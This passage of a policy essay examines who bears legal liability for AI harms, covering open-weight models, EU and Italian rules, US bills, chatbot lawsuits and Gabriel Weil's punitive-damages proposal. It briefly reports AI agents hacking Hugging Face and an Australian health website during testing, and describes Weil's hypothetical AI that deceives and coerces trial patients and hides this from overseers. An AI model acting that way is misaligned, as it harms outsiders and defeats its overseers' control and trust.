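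Lawmakers could hold a laboratory partly liable for an open model. A sensible division would make the laboratory answer for what it could have found out before release, the adapter for what it changed, and the deployer for how it used the result. Slater complains that safety bills often assume a single company develops a product, distributes it and governs what happens afterwards, which is not how open development works. In California, open-source developers pointed out such mismatches and won changes that, in his view, kept the safety goals intact. The law could also require a laboratory to offer a powerful model only as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, so that it could watch how people used the model while it could still withdraw it. In the United States, any rule requiring permission to publish might face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear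 whether weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

All of these duties suit dangers that a test can find. A laboratory can measure how well its model hacks into a network and withhold the model if the result is alarming. No test before release would show that staff in a country's clinics will one day be unable to work without the model. A ban on further releases would not reverse that dependence, because copies of the model don't wear out the way the gas in old refrigerators eventually leaks away, though they may go out of date.

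### Hosts and cloud companies

Many organisations that use open-weight models rent access from a cloud company that has installed a copy, because the largest models need specialised hardware. Epoch AI's data include versions of Moonshot's and Z.ai's models that run at two American hosting companies, Fireworks and Together. Such a host has some of the powers that the developer gave up: it can see who its customers are, refuse to serve a dangerous version and apply a correction for all of them at once.

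Hosts are also easier to reach than foreign laboratories. Sharma describes talk in Washington of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

A few large hubs and cloud companies could quickly remove a dangerous version of a model, which seems promising because most ordinary businesses would not go looking for another copy. Determined attackers would look for one, and they could share it among themselves.

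Hosts are even less able than the developers in the invented market to prevent a gradual loss of control. Any company with enough chips can offer the same open model, so a customer whom one host turns away can move to another without even changing models. A regulator could more realistically ask hosts to report how much use they see from hospitals, insurers or ministries, and add up the totals. That would recover some of the information lost when a developer publishes its weights. The count would miss everyone who runs a model in-house, which is getting easier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI of a year earlier or less.

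## Who must pay under today's law when an AI system does harm?

Courts award damages to people who can show that they suffered a loss themselves and that the defendant caused it. A patient misjudged by a triage system can often show both, but someone who complains that a whole country no longer has nurses able to judge urgency can show neither. The new European rules and pending American bills change this less than one would expect from the debate about them.

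### What a claimant must show

To win a negligence case, the ordinary claim for carelessness, a claimant must show four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would, the breach caused harm, and the law awards damages for that kind of harm.

Suppose that one of the 200 insurers in the invented market refuses a homeowner's unusual flood claim, and that nobody left in the industry can judge whether the software was right. She can sue the insurer on her policy, and the insurer must pay if the court decides that the policy covers the flood, though the court may struggle to find an expert witness who has not retired. She would have trouble suing over the loss of expertise across the whole industry.

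The insurer must handle her claim properly, but it has no general duty to the public to preserve its industry's skills. The developer is further removed because its contract is with the insurer.

Even if a duty existed, she could hardly prove a breach. In a 1947 case the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is careless when its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

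*B* < *P* × *L*.

When a precaution only reduces a danger, *P* is the reduction in the probability of harm. Suppose keeping enough trained staff costs an insurer €1 million a year, and losing the expertise would do €20 billion of damage. If one insurer's staff lower the yearly probability of that loss by one in 100,000, the precaution is worth only €200,000 a year, and under Hand's test the insurer may reasonably do without it. In the invented market, it took 61 insurers to prevent the harm. Their combined €61 million a year is worth spending if it lowers the yearly probability by more than about 0.3 percentage points. But a court judges each defendant's own conduct, and each insurer made a sensible choice.

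The homeowner must also show but-for causation, and the claim would fail against any one of the 170 firms because the harm would have happened without that firm's automation. American courts make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, because otherwise both people who started them would escape liability. That exception doesn't quite fit the insurers, since no single firm's automation would have been enough to cause the harm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary that courts often follow, extends the exception to contributions that are sufficient only in combination. A court that accepted this could treat all 170 firms as causes, but the homeowner would still have to prove the other three elements.

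Recognised damage may be the hardest requirement to meet. Courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but only in limited circumstances for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that follows from neither. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1972), workmen carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but nothing for the batches it could not start. People who never found work as claims handlers, or who pay more because nobody can spot an overcharge, have lost money much as the factory did on those later batches. A citizen's reduced influence over society is not even a financial loss.

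Product liability removes the first two elements. The claimant does not have to show carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused recognised damage. This strict liability helps people injured by a faulty machine, but people could gradually lose control to systems that have no defect. American law also treats a missing warning as a defect, so the homeowner might argue that the developer should have told insurers that they would lose their experienced staff. But insurers can work that out themselves, and a warning would not protect them from competitors who ignored it.

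### Software as a product in the EU

Under the old European rules, lawyers argued over whether software was a product. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles the question by covering software, whether installed or used through the cloud. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A correction published in May 2026 moved its start by a day, so it applies to products that first reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law, and Eversheds Sutherland expects the two regimes to run side by side for a time (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026).

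Each member state has to write the Directive into national law by the same date. In June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten other states had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Where a state is late, an injured person cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, but its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should also count as products there. Legal 500 reports that the consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and that the final report should follow late that year.

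The clinic in Porto is a good test of the new rules. Suppose its triage system, which underrates chest pain in women, sends a patient home, where she has a heart attack.

She can claim from the Lisbon company that sold the system. She can also claim from the Chinese laboratory as the manufacturer of a defective component, unless the laboratory is protected by the exclusion for free software supplied outside a commercial activity. If both are liable, either may have to pay her the full amount, and can then recover a share from the other. Neither can limit its liability to her by contract.

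Under the Directive, an organisation that develops a product for its own use can be a manufacturer, which might include a hospital that builds its own triage system. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, also becomes its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the danger. This test does not depend on how much computation the modification used, so a firm that removed a model's refusals and sold the result could be liable as a manufacturer even if it was far below the AI Act's computation threshold for becoming a provider.

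A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the recitals, which introduce and explain the EU text, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The EU's legislators disagreed with Matthias, who thought it unfair to blame a maker for what a learning machine does unpredictably. Manufacturers have a defence for defects that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed, though a member state may remove it for particular kinds of product.

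Liability also lasts longer where the manufacturer keeps control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. For hosted models, this puts the duty to pay on the company that can change the model, which is a good way to close an ownership gap. But it could also reward a developer for giving up that control by publishing the model's weights, though that incentive is probably weak compared with the commercial reasons for publishing.

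### How the Directive helps with proof

The patient in Porto still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the system was defective. It also presumes a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

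Courts also presume that a defect caused the harm when the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If the technology is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, she has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, and she need not explain how the AI system works internally. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, for example by showing that she would have had the same heart attack in hospital.

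These rules should help people with injuries like hers, because the company has the logs and the engineers while she has only her medical records. They would do little for the homeowner, because a wrongly refused insurance claim is a pure economic loss, which the Directive does not cover.

Under the Directive, only natural persons have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid an injured person may pursue the claim in their place. A company therefore cannot claim if its business fails because every firm in its industry relied on the same system. The Directive covers death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the person does not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Discrimination and invasion of privacy do not create liability on their own.

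Time limits also make it harder to claim for slow harms. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right also ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. In the invented insurance industry, the last experienced staff retired about ten years after the software arrived. If their absence then hurt someone, the right to claim over the original product could already have ended.

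### The withdrawn directive and Italy's substitute

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims that fall outside product liability, and published its proposal, the *AI Liability Directive*, on 28 September 2022. According to a comparison of the two laws on EUbusiness, it would have covered claims against anyone whose fault influenced an AI system that caused harm. Both individuals and companies could have claimed for any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination. Like the Product Liability Directive, it provided for disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions.

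The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). When the European Parliament debated the withdrawal on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told members that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement had been in sight (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already deal with some aspects of liability.

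Socialist and Green members want a new proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development too, and compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, thinks the EU already has a full rulebook. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the dispute mainly as one between these parties, which normally support the same Commission president. But the split is not entirely along party lines, since Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has maintained that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

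Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, makes the best argument for revival. He argues, Soares reports, that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating anyone, while people harmed by AI still struggle to prove fault and causation. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is also strong. The Product Liability Directive applies to products on the EU market or in use there, so it would not cover an unreleased model that attacked a European company from a test in California, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Parliament can ask for a new law, but only the Commission can propose one.

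The withdrawn directive would have done little about a gradual loss of control. It would have removed two of the limits that stop the homeowner and the failed company from claiming. But a claimant would still have needed a loss of their own, a particular output or failure of an AI system, and somebody at fault, and nobody is at fault if 170 insurers each make a reasonable decision.

Italy has since put some of the same tools into national law. Its Legislative Decree 160/2026, described in Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, took effect on 30 September. A court can order the opposing party or a third party to disclose system logs, risk documents and information about human oversight. If a party withholds documents that the AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. Where the damage stems from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes the causal link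 unless the defendant rebuts it. The claimant can ask who insures the defendant, must get an answer within 30 days, and can sue the insurer directly up to the policy limit.

The decree creates no new strict liability, so in most cases the claimant still has to show a breach of some duty. The AI Act will provide a particularly relevant duty for high-risk systems, requiring organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A hospital that no longer employed anyone able to check its emergency triage system would breach that duty, and an Italian patient harmed by the system could use the presumption. But the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even then, the patient would recover only for her own injury, and paying her would not restore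 the hospital's trained workforce.

Italy also made it a crime to leave out the required safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk system if this endangers life or safety. Companies can face fines and a ban on public contracts. This goes further than compensation because it applies even if nobody is injured, but a prosecutor must still trace the danger to one organisation's omission.

### American bills on agents and products

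In the United States, people harmed by AI depend mostly on state negligence and product liability law. The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, lets victims sue, but it fits AI agents poorly. Its offences generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. The Act also bars private suits over negligent software design.

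Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group.

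This division is sensible because each party answers for something it controls. The developer can test what an agent is able to do, and the operator chooses the agent's task and access. OpenAI held both roles in the Hugging Face attack, and it knew it was testing the agents' ability to hack. A law of this kind could not punish OpenAI retroactively for that attack, but it would make clear who the defendant is in the next one.

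Hawley presents liability as an alternative to the cooperation that several developers want. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September he rejected an exemption from competition law for AI companies and objected to "them colluding any further". He has reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for permission to coordinate. But without some public approval, an agreement among developers to limit their service, like the one that would help in the invented market, could break competition law.

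Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill as already introduced, and it was still pending on 9 November. That day, the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) warned that one large AI provider's new contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term settles who pays only between the provider and its customer, since an injured outsider never signed it. But a small business that uses an agent could end up paying for a fault that only the developer could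 have corrected.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is about product liability in general rather than hacking. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people and attorneys general sue a developer for careless design, missing warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous system. A deployer could also be liable, mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Congress has passed neither bill, and each will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

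The AI LEAD Act would help an injured patient more than either senator's speeches about hacking would. Neither bill makes anyone answerable for the combined effect of many systems that each work properly.

### Suits over chatbots

The American cases furthest along so far concern chatbots and young people's mental health. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a suit that year against Character.AI, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. The suit alleged that Character.AI neither alerted his mother nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

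The claim was in doubt because courts had often treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation, and the company argued that a chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She was willing to treat the app as a product where the complaint was about its design rather than the ideas in the conversations, and she declined to rule at that stage that its output was speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases in early 2026, so no jury decided them.

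In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died earlier that year, brought a similar claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that the chatbot had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

These cases are relevant to slow harms because the families describe harm that built up over weeks or months of conversations, each of which might have looked harmless alone. A court can deal with that because the harm fell on one person and the conversations are in one company's records. But if a million people each became slightly less willing to trust their own judgement, none of them would have a claim worth bringing.

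States can sometimes sue where individuals cannot. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 because one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. Kentucky had sued in January over harm to children. A state enforcing its consumer laws often does not have to prove that a particular person was hurt, and it can ask for changes as well as money, as California is doing in its suit against OpenAI. Such suits are probably the most useful existing kind when harm is spread across many people. But the state must still find a law the company broke, and no law forbids an insurer from relying on good software.

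### When the company has no money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026), and blamed legal, regulatory and operational pressures. It had been losing $8–9 million a month, largely on computing power and staff, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Court papers list its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each.

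Disney agreed to pay the company $20 million to license its technology, enough to cover little more than two months of the company's losses. The company hoped to sell itself by early December and said it might close the service if it found no buyer.

A bankruptcy filing stops most private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are normally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share what is left with other creditors. State regulators can usually continue their cases but cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Mint reports that Character.AI wants to use the bankruptcy to settle all the legal claims against it together.

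The company had already lost much of what made it valuable. Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024, and Disney hired its chief executive and several technical staff in 2026. The families who settled were lucky that Google was also a defendant. A later claimant may know who made the system but find that the maker has almost nothing left to pay damages with.

In Europe, the Product Liability Directive allows but does not require member states to compensate people when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, preferably without using public money. Italy's direct claim against insurers would help up to the policy limit, if the company had a policy that covered AI. Neither would pay for the damage caused by an industry's loss of expertise, because no claim for it would succeed.

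### When the company is abroad

EU law tries to ensure that an injured person can sue someone in the EU. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If it has neither, the company that stores and ships the product may be liable. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot identify one of these parties within a month.

Lawmakers designed this chain of substitutes for imported physical goods. A clinic can download a model from a Chinese laboratory's page with no importer or warehouse. The laboratory may not have a representative either, since the AI Act excuses many providers of free open models from appointing one. A court in Porto could still rule against the laboratory, but the patient would have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. She is better off suing the Lisbon company. The problem is smaller for the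 large hosted services. OpenAI, for example, serves European users through an Irish company.

American courts have had similar trouble. Robert Nicastro badly injured his hand on a British-made metal-cutting machine in New Jersey and sued the manufacturer in that state's courts. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that those courts had no power over the company because it had not directed its business at New Jersey in particular. The AI LEAD Act would at least remove the difficulty of serving foreign developers with lawsuits, by requiring them to appoint an agent in the United States.

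For countries outside the United States, the defendant will usually be American. A recent example involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI agents targeted what Dickinson Wright describes as a government website containing health information. They gained access on 18 June 2026, the government heard of it on 10 September, and OpenAI faced a hearing on 6 October. For the first twelve weeks, the victim did not know it had grounds for complaint, while the company that might be liable held the evidence.

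It is doubtful that individual Australians could recover anything. Since June 2025 they have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but only if the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. If agents read patients' records, each patient would have to show that OpenAI's own conduct met that standard, using logs that the company holds. The EU's new rules would not have helped them either, because they cover data that a defective product destroys or corrupts but leave leaked data to privacy law.

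### When the defendant is a state

Governments are among the deployers most likely to hand over important decisions, and suing them is a separate matter. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, that demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people. It calculated the debts from a crude average of their yearly income, and they had no legal basis. The government abandoned the method after people challenged it in court. It refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020, then a further A$475 million in 2025. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows that claimants can succeed against a state if they know what it did to them, as they did here because everybody affected had received a demand for a particular sum.

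Legal systems differ in how far they let people sue governments. The United States government allows some suits over its employees' negligence but keeps its immunity for policy choices, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government had not accepted strict liability. An agency's decision to let software decide benefit claims would probably count as a policy choice. Foreign governments are normally immune from suits over their official acts, and in many courts this would protect a state that sent AI agents to break into another country's networks.

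EU law is somewhat more generous. Under the Product Liability Directive, products made for a publicly financed service count as commercial, so a public hospital that injured a patient with its own triage software could be liable as its manufacturer. A member state may also have to pay if it fails to put a directive into national law. The European Court of Justice established this in *Francovich* (1991), after Italian workers lost wages when their employers became insolvent and Italy had not set up the guarantee fund that an EU directive required. Someone injured by an AI system in a country that misses the December deadline might make the same argument.

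None of this gives citizens a claim against a state for depending on AI too heavily. If a court did recognize such a claim, taxpayers would pay the damages, and in a gradual loss of control they are largely the same people as the victims.

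## Could liability be redesigned to reach harm without a single incident?

Today's law gives nobody a claim for a gradual loss of control, but legislators could change what claimants have to prove. The most developed proposal comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, who wants AI developers to pay for the catastrophes they risk as well as the injuries they cause. His scheme would probably make developers more careful about dangers that first appear as small accidents, but a gradual loss of control might not produce any. Some older legal tools divide a harm among several parties without proof of who caused what. One of these could reach further than Weil's scheme if legislators first allowed courts to assign a monetary value to an industry's lost expertise.

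### Paying for catastrophes that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes AI risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Weil argues that a developer would treat other people's risk as its own if it had to pay for the harm. Regulators would not have to tell it which precautions to take, which is an advantage when nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

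In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that American law falls short in two ways. First, a victim usually has to prove carelessness, which is hard if no expert can name a precaution that would have worked. Second, most of the expected harm comes from uninsurable risks, meaning catastrophes so large that no court could collect the award.

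Weil's solution to the first problem is strict liability, which American courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. He would treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way.

He would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its system unless it could afford a policy or raise enough capital to cover itself. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they would restrain a company whose managers did not believe in the danger. But Weil told the interviewer Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that policies usually cover at most around $10 billion. If each death is valued at $10 million, the figure American agencies use, such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

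For harm above that ceiling, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, normally to punish malice or recklessness. He would award them when a small accident suggests that the same system could have caused a catastrophe, so that the developer pays while it still can.

### How the damages would work

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and conceals this from its overseers. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

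Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is one plaintiff's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, here $2 billion.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct.
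- *EP* is an elasticity, which measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

If the system deceived all 100 patients in the same way, *EP* equals *EA* and each receives $2 billion × 1/100, or $20 million. Now suppose that it deceived only 50 and that a dosing error injured the other 50. If the elasticity is 1 for the deceived patients and 0.2 for the others, the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient then receives about $33.3 million and each of the others about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but more of it goes to the patients whose injuries are most closely related to the larger danger.

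The formula also discourages cosmetic fixes. If the company had cut injuries to 50 patients without making the system more honest, each patient's share would have doubled and the company would still have owed $2 billion. To pay less, it has to reduce *N*. But a company that prevents every small accident while leaving the large risk in place pays nothing, because nobody can sue.

The award depends heavily on how a court estimates *CT*. Suppose the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. The compensable harm expected beforehand was then $1 million, and the patients would receive $20 billion in total under the formula. The developer would pay only one time in ten, so the award has to be that large for it to bear the whole risk. But Weil suggests that courts could in practice use the harm the system actually did. That would reduce the award to $2 billion, and the developer's expected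 payment would be $200 million for a $2 billion risk. If the chance of a warning accident were one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion to make up for all the times when nothing happened, and no court could collect it.

Estimating *N* is harder still. Weil would have evaluators test each route to catastrophe separately, first for whether the system could take it and then for whether it would. The jury would base its estimate on what a reasonable developer could have known when it trained or deployed the system, so the later accident would not inflate the figure. He accepts that juries would be inaccurate, but thinks this matters only if they err systematically in one direction. He also points out that a regulator needs a similar estimate to decide how strict a rule should be, and has to make it before anything has gone wrong.

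*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that small harms linked to the large risk may be hard to find, and that the signal to developers would be too indirect and noisy to improve their conduct much. The constitutional problem is serious because the clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable. Weil concedes that existing doctrine is a formidable barrier but believes that state courts or legislatures could reform it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. That could also change conduct early, but only if the government could set an accurate price,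 so the difficulty of estimating *N* would remain.

### Where Weil's proposal stops

Under the formula, the patient in Porto whose chest pain the clinic's triage system underrated would receive no punitive damages for the risk of gradual loss of control. A developer that corrects the fault lowers her expected harm, but it also gives the clinic less reason to keep nurses who can judge urgency themselves. The correction does nothing to reduce the risk of dependence and may increase it, so the elasticity in her case is zero or negative.

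*The limits of liability* (Weil, August 2024) lists the problems that liability handles badly, and a gradual loss of control has nearly all of them. One is structural harm, such as the effect of AI-generated misinformation on elections, which is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. Another is harm that comes at the end of a long causal chain. For example, a leading developer may release information that helps its rivals catch up, and other companies may then hurry and take less care. Weil thinks it is neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first developer liable for the result. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe works through chains of this kind.

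The list also includes uninsurable risks that are not preceded by warning accidents, developers that move to countries with weaker rules, and developers with too few assets in the country where people are hurt. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Governments are often immune from suits, and officials respond more to political than to financial pressure. Liability would therefore do little about a ministry that runs its offices on AI.

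Weil supports taxing carbon because every tonne does the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. He prefers liability for AI because he expects that a specific system will usually hurt specific people. That reasoning counts against liability for gradual loss of control, whose victims are as diffuse as those of climate change. But a tax would be difficult too, because there is no convenient unit like the tonne. A legislator could count the organisations that can no longer work without AI, but that would be a much rougher measure.

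### Could strict liability make developers less careful?

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against AI developers. He gives the example of a company with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chances of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

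Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this problem. A $10 billion policy would pay out in full in either disaster, and each disaster is equally likely, so an insurer would charge the same premium for both releases. Weil's punitive damages could distinguish between the two releases, because *N* is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second, but only if a small accident brought the company to court first.

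Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what counts as carelessness. Weil argues that negligence law judges how a company carries out an activity, so it cannot reach the decision to build a dangerous system. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find it careless to sell something too dangerous to sell. He seems right about a single model that steals or encourages a teenager's suicide. It would be much harder to persuade a jury that a company was careless to sell insurers good claims software on the grounds that other companies were selling it too.

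Another of Ramakrishnan's worries matters more for slow harms. A company that investigates the risks of its product creates evidence that plaintiffs can use, so liability can discourage investigation. Anthropic's figures on how often users delegate complete tasks are among the few public signs of how quickly people are handing over work to AI. If developers could be sued for their customers' dependence, they would have a reason to stop collecting such figures, or at least to stop publishing them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, and that public bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

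### The cost to innovation

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries more about what liability would prevent. In his Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he observes that American companies have often done well where the law limited their liability, as it did for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Software companies disclaim liability in their contracts and have generally been difficult to sue. Ball fears that applying tort law rigorously could end much of the growth that followed. But he doubts that this protection can last for AI and isn't sure that it should.

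He would rather trade it for something, such as a regulator or an industry body that sets good practice, with protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) develops a version in which private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models.

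Ball's other idea is to share the risk by contract. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate terms for each use. A developer might agree to cover most losses for a florist and far fewer for a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and the contracts could include compensation for outsiders who are harmed. This could improve conduct before harm happens, since both sides would have to consider which harms each can prevent, and a riskier use would cost more.

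In a gradual loss of control, however, both parties to the contract gain from the delegation. An insurer and its AI supplier, for example, have no reason to bargain over how many people across the industry can still settle a claim. Ball does not offer his contracts as a remedy for catastrophic risks, and he concedes that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to reduce them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

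Weil answers the innovation objection by arguing that strict liability discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits. If AI also benefits outsiders, governments can subsidise it directly, which he thinks is better targeted than letting developers impose risks on strangers. But courts would charge for the harm automatically, while a subsidy depends on somebody voting for it. Ramakrishnan describes an open-weight model that helps some attackers but many more defenders. Under strict liability, its developer pays for the attacks that succeed and receives nothing for those the model helps stop.

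A narrower worry is that only large companies can afford lawsuits. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation partly because differing state liability rules would disadvantage small developers. Legislators can reduce much of this disadvantage by deciding who is liable.

### Adding up small injuries

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, would make some AI developers strictly liable, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The bill, summarised in the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would apply only to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. Users, universities, ordinary software firms and companies that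 deploy the models would be exempt from the new liability, and developers could not pass the cost to them by contract.

The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over any 12 months. A triage model that contributed to ten deaths a month across hundreds of hospitals would pass that threshold within a year, even if no single hospital noticed a pattern. At eight deaths a month, the total would be 96, just below the threshold. The bill therefore covers harm without a single incident, as long as the harm consists of ordinary injuries that people can trace to one model.

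The bill's listed harms do not include losing influence or skills, so it would not help the homeowner whose insurers had all forgotten how to settle an unusual claim. It would also hold developers of open-weight models liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for only five years after release, while in the hypothetical insurance market the last experienced staff retired after about ten years.

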